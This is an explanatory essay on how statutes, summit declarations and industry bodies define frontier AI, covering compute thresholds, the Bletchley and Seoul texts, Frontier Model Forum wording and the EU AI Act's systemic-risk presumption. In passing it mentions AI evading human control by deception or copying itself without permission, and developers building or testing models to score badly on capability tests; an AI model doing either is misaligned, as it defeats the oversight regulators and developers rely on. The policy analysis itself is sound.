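# How laws and declarations define frontier AI

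## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do

Frontier AI is a common name for the most advanced general-purpose AI models of the day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, several governments have written, or tried to write, special rules for these models out of concern that they could do damage that weaker models could not. According to Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, three US states and the European Union have such statutes, and there is a draft bill in the US House of Representatives. The EU's term for such a model is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", President Biden's 2023 executive order used "dual-use foundation model", and California's statute uses "frontier model". Each term is meant to cover only a small group of AI models, so the law needs a test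 that somebody can apply to tell which models belong to it.

Most of the tests concern how developers make the models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26, the figure in California's law, would take about 10,000 of those chips running at full speed for a year. A figure like 10^26, written into a law as the point where a rule begins to apply, is called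 a compute threshold.

Another frequently used term is "foundation model", which means a model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many different tasks. The large language models inside chatbots are the standard example, while a model trained only on weather records would not count.

### A speed limit without a number

In the mid-1990s Montana had no numerical speed limit for cars in daytime. State law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", and listed factors to consider, such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road. In March 1996 a highway patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry and almost empty road. On his appeal, *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court judges asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been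 lawful there, and the attorney general could not name one. About 190 officers each applied the statute by personal judgment. When one judge suggested that a driver therefore doesn't know the limit, the attorney general agreed, but said drivers had "a lot of good guidance".

The court struck the rule down as void for vagueness by four votes to three, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). Under that doctrine, a penal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and juries to make up the standard themselves. Montana then set a limit of 75 miles per hour on its interstate highways, according to Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

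A statute that put duties on "the most advanced AI models" without defining them would leave a developer, much like Stanko, unable to tell what the law required. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, describes the consequences. Some companies would comply with rules that did not apply to them, out of caution, while others would wrongly assume they were exempt and face punishment. The public would also suffer from weaker protection, more expensive enforcement and more lawsuits about what the law covers.

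A limit of 75 is crude. It forbids 80 on a straight, dry, empty road, where 80 may be safe, and permits 70 in freezing fog. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases it was not meant for, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it was meant for. Any single number will be both. The Montana judges pointed out that the laws against reckless and careless driving still covered anyone who endangered others, so the limit was never the only rule against dangerous driving.

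Schuett (2019) turned these ideas into a checklist in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. A legal definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise and understandable. It should also be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett traced the demand for precision to the EU principle of legal certainty and to the American vagueness doctrine that decided Stanko's case. The objection to over-inclusion comes from the principle of proportionality, under which regulation should go no further than its purpose requires. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that each element of a definition should correspond to something observable or documented, so that an official can check it without deep technical expertise.

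These requirements conflict because a precise number quickly becomes outdated, while flexible wording tends to be vague. Schuett found that existing definitions of "AI" were flexible enough but vague and badly over-inclusive. He recommended that lawmakers define the scope of their rules by particular techniques, uses and capabilities instead of the term "AI".

### Where the term came from

The term "frontier AI" spread through policy circles in 2023, largely through a July white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics, and think-tank researchers. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe ...". Its examples were helping a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical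 weapon, mass-producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. The paper did not consider any existing foundation model to have such capabilities, so a definition limited to models that already had them would have covered no models. It also called for some precautions to apply before anyone knew what a new model could do, and nobody could reliably predict when a given ability would appear. It advised assuming that the next generation of leading models might qualify.

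The word "foundation" also matters because it excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. The paper mentions a drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to find toxic molecules, and which generated more than 40,000 candidates. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should cover such systems.

The word "frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models, but this definition depends on how dangerous the model is. Later papers mostly follow the word's ordinary meaning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under these definitions, a harmless model can count as frontier AI,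 and a dangerous model stops counting after a couple of years even if it is still just as dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues said that their definition was not precise enough to serve as a legal test, and they explored alternatives in an appendix. One would cover every foundation model trained with more than, say, 10^26 FLOP. Another would cover only models likely to be more capable than the most capable model already shown to be safe. That threshold would adjust as regulators learned more, but someone would have to judge whether a new algorithm or a better data set made a planned model riskier than the old one, probably using information that the developer regards as secret. They found none of the options fully satisfying. They expected any definition to cover too many models, so they wanted a clear exemption for those with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. Small and academic developers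 would then not have to wonder whether the rules applied to them.

### What a definition can measure

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sorts existing and proposed definitions by the elements they use. The most common elements are technical inputs, namely training compute, the number of parameters, and the size or type of the data set. Their great advantage is that a company can know before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully, and Heim and Koessler explain that the model's design and the amount of data are enough to estimate the compute in advance. Outsiders can check too, since a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Spending also rises with compute: by Heim and Koessler's rough estimate, the computing for 10^26 operations cost about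 $70 million in 2024, ten times as much as for 10^25.

Capabilities are what the finished model can do, which is much closer to what lawmakers worry about. Testers measure them with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and with red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Testers can only do this once the model exists, and forecasts of capabilities have been unreliable. Slightly different wording in a prompt can produce a very different score, and failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. A developer that does not want the law to cover its model also has a reason to build or test it so that it scores badly. However, a capability test does not become outdated when developers learn to get more out of the same compute.

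A definition could also refer directly to risk, meaning how likely a model is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. In theory this is the best targeted option, because it could exempt a model that is very capable but demonstrably safe. It is also the hardest to carry out, because there is little history to draw on and the risk depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can cope if they do. Before training, a developer can only speculate about these things. Biden's executive order combined capability and risk, covering models that perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security.

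Deployment context means who uses a model, and how many of them. The EU already regulates online platforms this way, with extra duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. For harms that grow with the number of people exposed, user numbers make sense. But nobody knows them until after release, and the developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may never know them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* regards this element as a supplement, too weak to carry a definition alone. (It also discusses defining models by how little regulators know about them.)

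Another possible test is the size of the developer, by head count or revenue. A company knows its size long before training, and officials can usually look it up. Size measures the ability to pay for compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, advised against general tests of developer size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build a highly influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by head count. Meanwhile, a giant company in another industry would qualify just by experimenting with AI. California's legislature later used revenue anyway, but only in addition to a compute threshold.

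### A proxy for a proxy

Training compute is an easily measured proxy for a model's capability, which in turn is a proxy for the risk that lawmakers care about. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, in a pattern that researchers describe with scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks. More capable models can do more harm, both because people can misuse them for worse things and because more people come to depend on them.

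Compute is only loosely tied to capability. Bigger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Capability is even more loosely tied to risk, since a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people fixing them and to people exploiting them. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), on AI and weapons controls, makes the deeper objection that a compute threshold amounts to a theory of what risk is, one that gives more weight to what inspectors can count than to users' intentions.

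Compute thresholds are also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that developers have little to gain from cutting compute to escape the law, because they would get a weaker model. That argument is weaker now. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities from below a threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more compute when the model answers questions. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were using the compute of pre-training, the first stage of training, as their example of how a proxy can go wrong, because later training and compute at the time of use had come to matter more.

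A legal definition of frontier AI has to let a company tell whether the law applies to it. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a capability-based definition and keep it current. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already defines the term by capabilities, with no fixed threshold and a boundary that shifts with the tools and permissions a model has. That definition is fine in a research report, but it would be of very little use to a company that is planning a training run and has to decide whether to file paperwork. Brundage and colleagues, whose own definition depends on benchmark scores, concede that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies concerned.

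The usual compromise is to use compute as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that better evidence, mostly from those tests, should determine whether heavier duties apply. The California report largely agrees. This approach makes over-inclusion much less of a problem, because a harmless model caught by the filter faces only a modest burden. It doesn't reduce under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage unless the law has another way to cover it.

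### Five questions for any definition

1. What does the law classify? It could be a model, a system (the model together with the software and tools around it), or a company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines only models, whereas Brundage and colleagues include systems.

2. By what test? A single number is one possibility. Others are a list of factors to weigh and a comparison with rival models.

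3. Who decides? If developers judge for themselves whether they are covered, many may conclude that they are not; the California report cites an earlier New York AI policy as a warning. If an agency decides, it may have to defend its reading in court. In 2010 the US Department of Energy ruled that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 was too powerful to be small. The department won, but under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

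4. When? A rule about protecting a model from theft during training is useless if the developer only learns after release that it applied.

5. How does the test change? A fixed threshold stays where it is until someone amends it. A relative definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of the time, moves by itself, and a developer can fall under it or out of it because of what a competitor released.

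## Frontier AI as the most advanced models of the day: the Bletchley Declaration and UK usage

The best-known relative definition of frontier AI comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short text which the UK government published. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed it at the summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Roughly speaking, a model belongs to the frontier if it is as good as the best ones around. The declaration contains no compute threshold or list of models. Its definition is easy to understand but much harder to apply to an actual model.

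### The Bletchley wording

The definition is part of a sentence about where "particular safety risks" arise. It begins with "highly capable general-purpose AI models", including foundation models, that "could perform" many different tasks. A phrase between dashes adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The test is at the end of the sentence: "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

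The term "general-purpose" accounts for most of what the definition excludes. A chess program, however well it plays, is excluded because it is narrow AI, meaning AI that does one task or a few related ones well. "Highly capable" adds almost nothing, since any model that matches the best ones is highly capable. "Could perform" is looser than "can perform" and might include a model that needs further work before it can do the full range of tasks.

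The clause on narrow AI includes some of the systems that "general-purpose" excluded. The drafters were presumably thinking of cybersecurity and biotechnology, which they name later in the same paragraph as areas of special concern. But the sentence requires only that the narrow AI be "relevant" and potentially harmful, and the drafters don't specify there what it must be relevant to.

The Declaration also varies its terms. Its definition covers models, but the same paragraph mentions "frontier AI systems". A later paragraph assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to those developing "frontier AI capabilities", in particular AI systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". This last phrase could describe all frontier AI or only the most dangerous part of it. A chatbot with web search and a memory is a system built around a model, and it is unclear whether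 the chatbot or the bare model should be compared with the most advanced models.

The signatories included the United States and China, along with Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. They could all accept a vague boundary because little depended on it. They promised to cooperate on research and to build "respective risk-based policies", but each country stayed free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, and nobody faces punishment for misreading the Declaration. A numerical threshold would probably have been much harder to agree on, since the United States and China would have had to discuss whose models were above it.

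### "Today" and "match"

Does "today" mean the day of signing or the day of reading?

If "today" in the Bletchley Declaration means the day of signing, the threshold stays fixed at the capability of the best models of November 2023, in practice OpenAI's GPT-4. Almost everybody would eventually pass it. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, provides figures for a rough estimate of how soon. The computing for GPT-4 reportedly cost $50 million. Better algorithms were roughly halving the compute needed for a given result every year, while the price of computing for AI was falling by about 30% a year. Three years of both trends would reduce $50 million to about $2 million ($50 million × 0.5³ × 0.7³). So if the trends held, a modestly funded startup could train a "frontier" model by November 2026.

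It makes more sense to read "today" as the day of reading, so that the threshold rises as the field advances, and the rest of the text supports this. The signatories wrote of a "rapid and uncertain rate of change" and wanted to keep their understanding up to date as capabilities increased. The discussion paper, which uses nearly the same definition, also warns that future frontier systems might not be built on large language models, so its drafters clearly expected changes in which systems counted as frontier AI. Later readers have also taken the phrase this way. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a November 2026 white paper by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, repeats "today's most advanced models" three years after the summit and describes the result as a moving boundary.

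If the bar moves, a model can drop out of the category while remaining just as dangerous.

There is a reasonable defence of defining frontier AI as the most advanced models of the day. The Bletchley signatories were worried about frontier capabilities partly because these were "not fully understood" and so hard to predict. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that, other things being equal, people understand the most capable systems least because they are new. On this view, being at the frontier is a proxy for being unfamiliar, and a two-year-old model that thousands of researchers have already tested no longer needs the same scrutiny. This is a good argument for focusing testing on new models, but a much weaker one for dropping safeguards on older ones, because a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after testers have discovered that it can.

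"Match" is harder to interpret than "today" because it has no obvious reading. The Declaration sets no margin, so it is unclear whether a model that scores 2% below the leader matches it. It is also unclear which capabilities count. The leading models have different strengths, so if a model had to match every capability of every leading model, the leaders themselves could fail. If one capability were enough, a mediocre model could qualify by being excellent at translation. The signatories presumably meant something like overall ability, but that requires deciding how much weight to give translation relative to programming or biology.

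A model's measured ability also changes after release. The UK government's discussion paper lists ways of getting more out of an existing model without much computing: better prompts, tools such as web browsers, further training on specialised data, combining several AI systems, and better "scaffolds", which are programs that let a model plan a task and carry it out step by step. A model that falls short of the frontier on its release day might therefore reach it six months later because someone outside the company wrote a better scaffold, and the developer might not know.

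The Declaration's clause on narrow AI is ambiguous. If the dashes around it work like brackets, only general-purpose models have to match or exceed today's most advanced models. Any "relevant" narrow AI that could cause harm then counts as frontier AI, even a crude old program for guessing passwords. If the requirement also applies to narrow AI, it is unclear what a narrow model has to match. A tool that designs proteins can't do most of what GPT-4 can do, so it would fail a comparison of general ability. On its own task, it might beat every chatbot even if it is years behind other protein tools. The comparison only makes sense against the best models in the same field, and the Declaration's wording doesn't provide for that.

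### Before Bletchley, and at the later summits

In October 2023, just before the summit, the British government used a simpler definition than the declaration's. Its discussion paper covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many tasks and, as in the declaration, match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. Its examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The definition has no clause on narrow AI, and the paper excludes three narrow systems by name: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and DALL·E 3, which makes images.

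Officials used this definition in at least two more papers. One, on companies' safety practices, contrasts frontier AI with narrow AI such as chess programs, according to the law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes*. In another, the Government Office for Science called it "the government's chosen definition" and took it to cover mainly very large neural networks of the transformer type, the design behind current chatbots (GO-Science, 2023). The discussion paper itself carries a notice that it is not government policy. The British papers' definition excluded AlphaFold, while the Declaration's, published a few days later, might include it if someone considered it relevant and potentially harmful.

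Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed voluntary promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" with capabilities that match or exceed those in "the most advanced models". This definition omits the Bletchley Declaration's clause on narrow AI and the word "today's". It adds "or systems", which brings in products built around a model, but still compares them with the most advanced models rather than the most advanced systems.

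At Seoul, the companies agreed that every mention of AI models or systems in the document refers only to frontier ones, so the definition limits their commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below those thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also IBM, Samsung, Cohere and the Korean company Naver. Taken literally, the definition means that a company whose best model trails the leaders has promised nothing about that model, and that a leader is released from its promise if competitors overtake it.

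A more charitable reading is that each company should apply the promises to its own strongest models. Every company would then have obligations to meet. This reading would also help with timing, because the companies said they would assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". At that stage nobody can test how the finished model compares with those of its rivals, but a company knows which of its own projects is the most ambitious. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and each judges for itself which of its models count.

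The governments at Seoul were meanwhile moving towards a test based on what a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against others. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations committed to develop shared risk thresholds and to agree when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for instance by helping somebody build a chemical or biological weapon. The ministerial statement, in a copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also covers a model's ability to evade human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission.

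After Seoul, the summits moved away from defining frontier AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh) traces the change in focus from the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley, through public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure in Paris, to adoption and development in New Delhi. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 did not revise the definition. Neither Britain, which had supplied the definition's wording, nor the United States signed the statement. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that the organisers had sidelined discussion of risks.

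A note at the top of the Paris text, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civil applications of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". If that describes the earlier summits correctly, a model that an army built for its own use would also have been outside the discussions at Bletchley and Seoul, even if it was better than anything on the market.

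In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, this time including Britain, the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. The full text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), does not contain the word "frontier". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) criticised it for avoiding the fact that a handful of economies and companies hold the computing power, data and know-how needed to build frontier models.

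The word "frontier" still appeared in a separate pledge for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), the pledge brought together "leading frontier AI companies" and India's domestic innovators. The Indian firms did not have to match the most advanced models to take part, so "frontier" in the title is closer to a brand name than a definition.

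### The word in British government

The British government adopted the word "frontier" before the Bletchley summit. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and by September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" describes a model's rank among other models, which can change, whereas a foundation model remains one however old it gets. At the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. A minister told the UK Parliament that its job was to build "public sector capability to conduct safety testing". The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

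In February 2024, in its response to the consultation on its AI white paper, the government replaced the single term with three categories. Highly capable general-purpose AI kept the old definition almost word for word. Highly capable narrow AI meant models that do a small set of tasks, usually in one field such as biology, at a level that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. Agentic AI meant systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. This improved on the Bletchley Declaration because narrow AI now clearly has to pass a "match or exceed" test, which excludes a crude password guesser, though the text does not say that the comparison is with other models in the same field. The categories overlap, since a general-purpose model with the right software around it is also an agent. In the same document, the government suggested training compute and capability benchmarks as possible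 ways to decide which developers any future law should cover, in effect conceding that the "match or exceed" test could not decide this alone.

A new government took office in July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, it promised to seek appropriate legislation for the developers of "the most powerful" AI models, but it did not define the phrase. "Powerful" might mean capable, dangerous or large, and "most" leaves the number of models open. By the end of 2025 ministers had not introduced a bill, and Maldonado's list of places with frontier AI statutes does not include the UK. The government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, but the code covers AI systems in general and so doesn't need to define frontier AI.

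With no statute defining frontier AI, the UK has in practice relied on naming companies and inviting them to take part. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the session at Bletchley where leaders backed joint testing of new models. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Inviting them did not require measuring whether Inflection's model matched OpenAI's. No Chinese company was present, and neither was the Chinese government, although China had signed the Declaration.

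The Institute can't test every model. Brundage and colleagues put its resources at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which is a lot for a body of this kind but little compared with the industry. In a February 2024 note on its approach, the Institute said it would choose models by their estimated risk to national security and society, taking into account how easily people could get them. This differs from the Bletchley definition, because a freely available model some way behind the most advanced ones could take priority over them.

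Developers also have a say, because the Institute has relied on them for access to models before release. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for such testing, but according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Access can be useful, and Brundage and colleagues credit the British institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But defining a model as frontier AI is of little help if its developer can refuse access.

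### Measuring the lag in months

Other organisations have tried to make "the most advanced models" precise enough to use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* first defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition was worse than the Bletchley one because no existing model could meet it. The founders presumably had the next generation in mind, but they also limited membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, so, read literally, no organisation was eligible to join.

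The later version, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, is far better because it replaces "today" with a rolling date and "match" with a comparison that someone could carry out. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The evidence can come from a range of ordinary benchmarks or from tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could join.

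Brundage and colleagues set a one-year limit on how far a model or system can trail the best performance of the day across many general benchmarks. They describe their definition as similar to the Forum's, and say the main difference is that theirs includes systems. The two definitions also differ when two models are equally good.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it was the strongest model on the market when the Bletchley summit met. For simplicity, we assume that the first model to beat it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024. We also consider a hypothetical model with exactly GPT-4's scores, released by a new developer on 1 February 2025. The table shows which of these models count as frontier models on which dates.

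| Model and date | Bletchley, "today" as day of signing | Bletchley, "today" as day of reading | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2 November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4, 1 February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomer equal to GPT-4, 1 February 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4, 1 April 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |

In February 2025, GPT-4 still beats every *other* model that has been out for a year, so it remains in the Forum's category. The newcomer does not qualify, because it only ties with GPT-4, which has been out for almost two years. Brundage and colleagues consider only how far a model is behind the best one. The best model was at GPT-4's level until eleven months earlier, so both models are less than a year behind. In March 2025, Claude 3 Opus has been out for a year, and GPT-4 drops out under both definitions even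 though GPT-4 itself has not changed.

These dates are open to dispute. Google's Gemini Ultra reached the public about a month before Claude 3 Opus, with better reported scores than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. If Turbo counts as a separate and better model, GPT-4 leaves the Forum's category in November 2024, four months sooner. Someone therefore has to choose the benchmarks and decide when an update counts as a new model. Someone also has to decide what "widely deployed" means. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 on its first day, but OpenAI did not open it to all paying software developers until July 2023.

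The Forum's wording could also leave the frontier category empty if progress stalls. Suppose two models tie for first place and nothing better appears for over a year. Neither outperforms the other and both have been out for more than 12 months, so neither is a frontier model, even though they are still in use and are the two best in the world. Both would still qualify under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper concedes a milder version of the problem, in which a slowdown in benchmark scores would leave very few systems in scope and a burst of progress would bring in a great many.

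Unreleased models are another hard case. The Forum counts time only from wide deployment, so an unreleased model never raises the standard for other models, though it can be a frontier model itself if its developer tests it. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, the effect of an unreleased model depends on whether the state of the art includes secret models. If it does, outsiders can't tell what the state of the art is, and a company might wrongly believe that its own model is still within a year of it.

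A definition based on general ability will also miss some specialist models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring badly on general benchmarks. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would be enough for a system to qualify. The Forum's reference to tests of high-risk capabilities partly addresses this, but it covers only general-purpose models, so a narrow biological model is excluded whatever its score.

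However, a relative definition, unlike a numerical threshold, keeps up with the field without amendments and keeps attention on models that nobody has much experience with. The two 12-month definitions are used to decide who may join an industry body and which systems a research paper covers. They suit those purposes, since a wrong answer does little harm in either case.

If a law defined frontier AI as the most advanced models of the day, a company that had to file documents or pay a fine would need to know its competitors' scores as well as its own before training finished. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators more often rely on computing power, revenue or spending, and this difficulty helps explain why. The European Union has nevertheless put a comparison with the most advanced models into binding law, under the name "high-impact capabilities", and paired it with a compute threshold.

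## General-purpose AI models with systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for the most advanced AI models. The articles that define these models call them "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and do not use the word "frontier". The name is slightly misleading, because the classification depends on a model's capabilities, and in practice on the compute used to train it, far more than on any estimate of its risk. The companies that develop these models and put them on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

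A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it. Much of the practical detail comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

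In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the classification rules. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages, which mark new and amended passages in the consolidated texts, show no changes to either article. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, also reports that they rolled back nothing already in force, and the rules on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

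### What counts as general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model is general to a significant degree, competently does "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition mentions, but does not require, the usual training method, which is self-supervision on a large amount of data (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels). It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

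The Act does not define how many tasks make a wide range, and the European Commission decided that it could not write a list of tasks. The Commission instead offers an "indicative criterion", under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. Language can be written or spoken, and computer code counts as text. Ten of the A100 chips from the earlier example could do that much training if they ran at full speed for a year.

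The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The one-billion figure comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The Commission looks at the output because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

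The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison of the draft and final texts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure tenfold because academic groups and research non-profits had trained the smaller models among its reference examples purely for research, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act was meant for. The number therefore partly reflects a view about who should have to comply, as well as a finding about when models become versatile.

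The criterion is only a first guess at whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission gives nine examples of models that are out of scope, and says six of them meet the criterion. One is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It produces text and is at ten times the compute threshold, but it does only one thing. Another is a music generator, which technically produces speech because its songs have lyrics. A third sharpens images, and the Commission says it meets the criterion even though the criterion mentions only images made from text. An unusually versatile model can also count as general-purpose despite being trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

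This is a sensible way to use a proxy. Most companies can get a quick answer from the number, and the Act's wording overrides it when it is obviously wrong. The number helps less in awkward cases, where companies still have to work out what "a wide range of distinct tasks" means.

The systemic-risk threshold applies only to general-purpose models. It would not apply to a weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP, even though that amount of compute is far above the threshold.

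### High-impact capabilities

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is almost the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, but the Act is backed by fines. The Act omits the Declaration's confusing clause on narrow AI and compares general-purpose models only with each other. It also replaces "present" with "recorded", which suggests that someone must measure a capability before it can raise the threshold. That would help prevent secret models from raising the threshold, although the definition doesn't specify whether a developer's private records are enough.

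The word "today's" is also gone, and the European Commission has settled the question it raised about whether the level is fixed. The Commission expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". When a provider disputes its model's classification, the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

"Match" is as unclear in the Act as it was in the Bletchley Declaration. Article 51 requires an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but doesn't name a benchmark or set a margin. The Commission can do both through secondary legislation. A developer relying on Article 3(64) alone would have to compare its model with its rivals' and guess how close its capabilities must be to count as a match.

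### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Because this is a presumption and not a definition, the provider of a model above the threshold is free to prove that the model lacks those capabilities.

The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the figure. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total, because training after the main run also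 counts. A company that modifies someone else's high-impact model can also trigger the presumption, under a separate compute rule.

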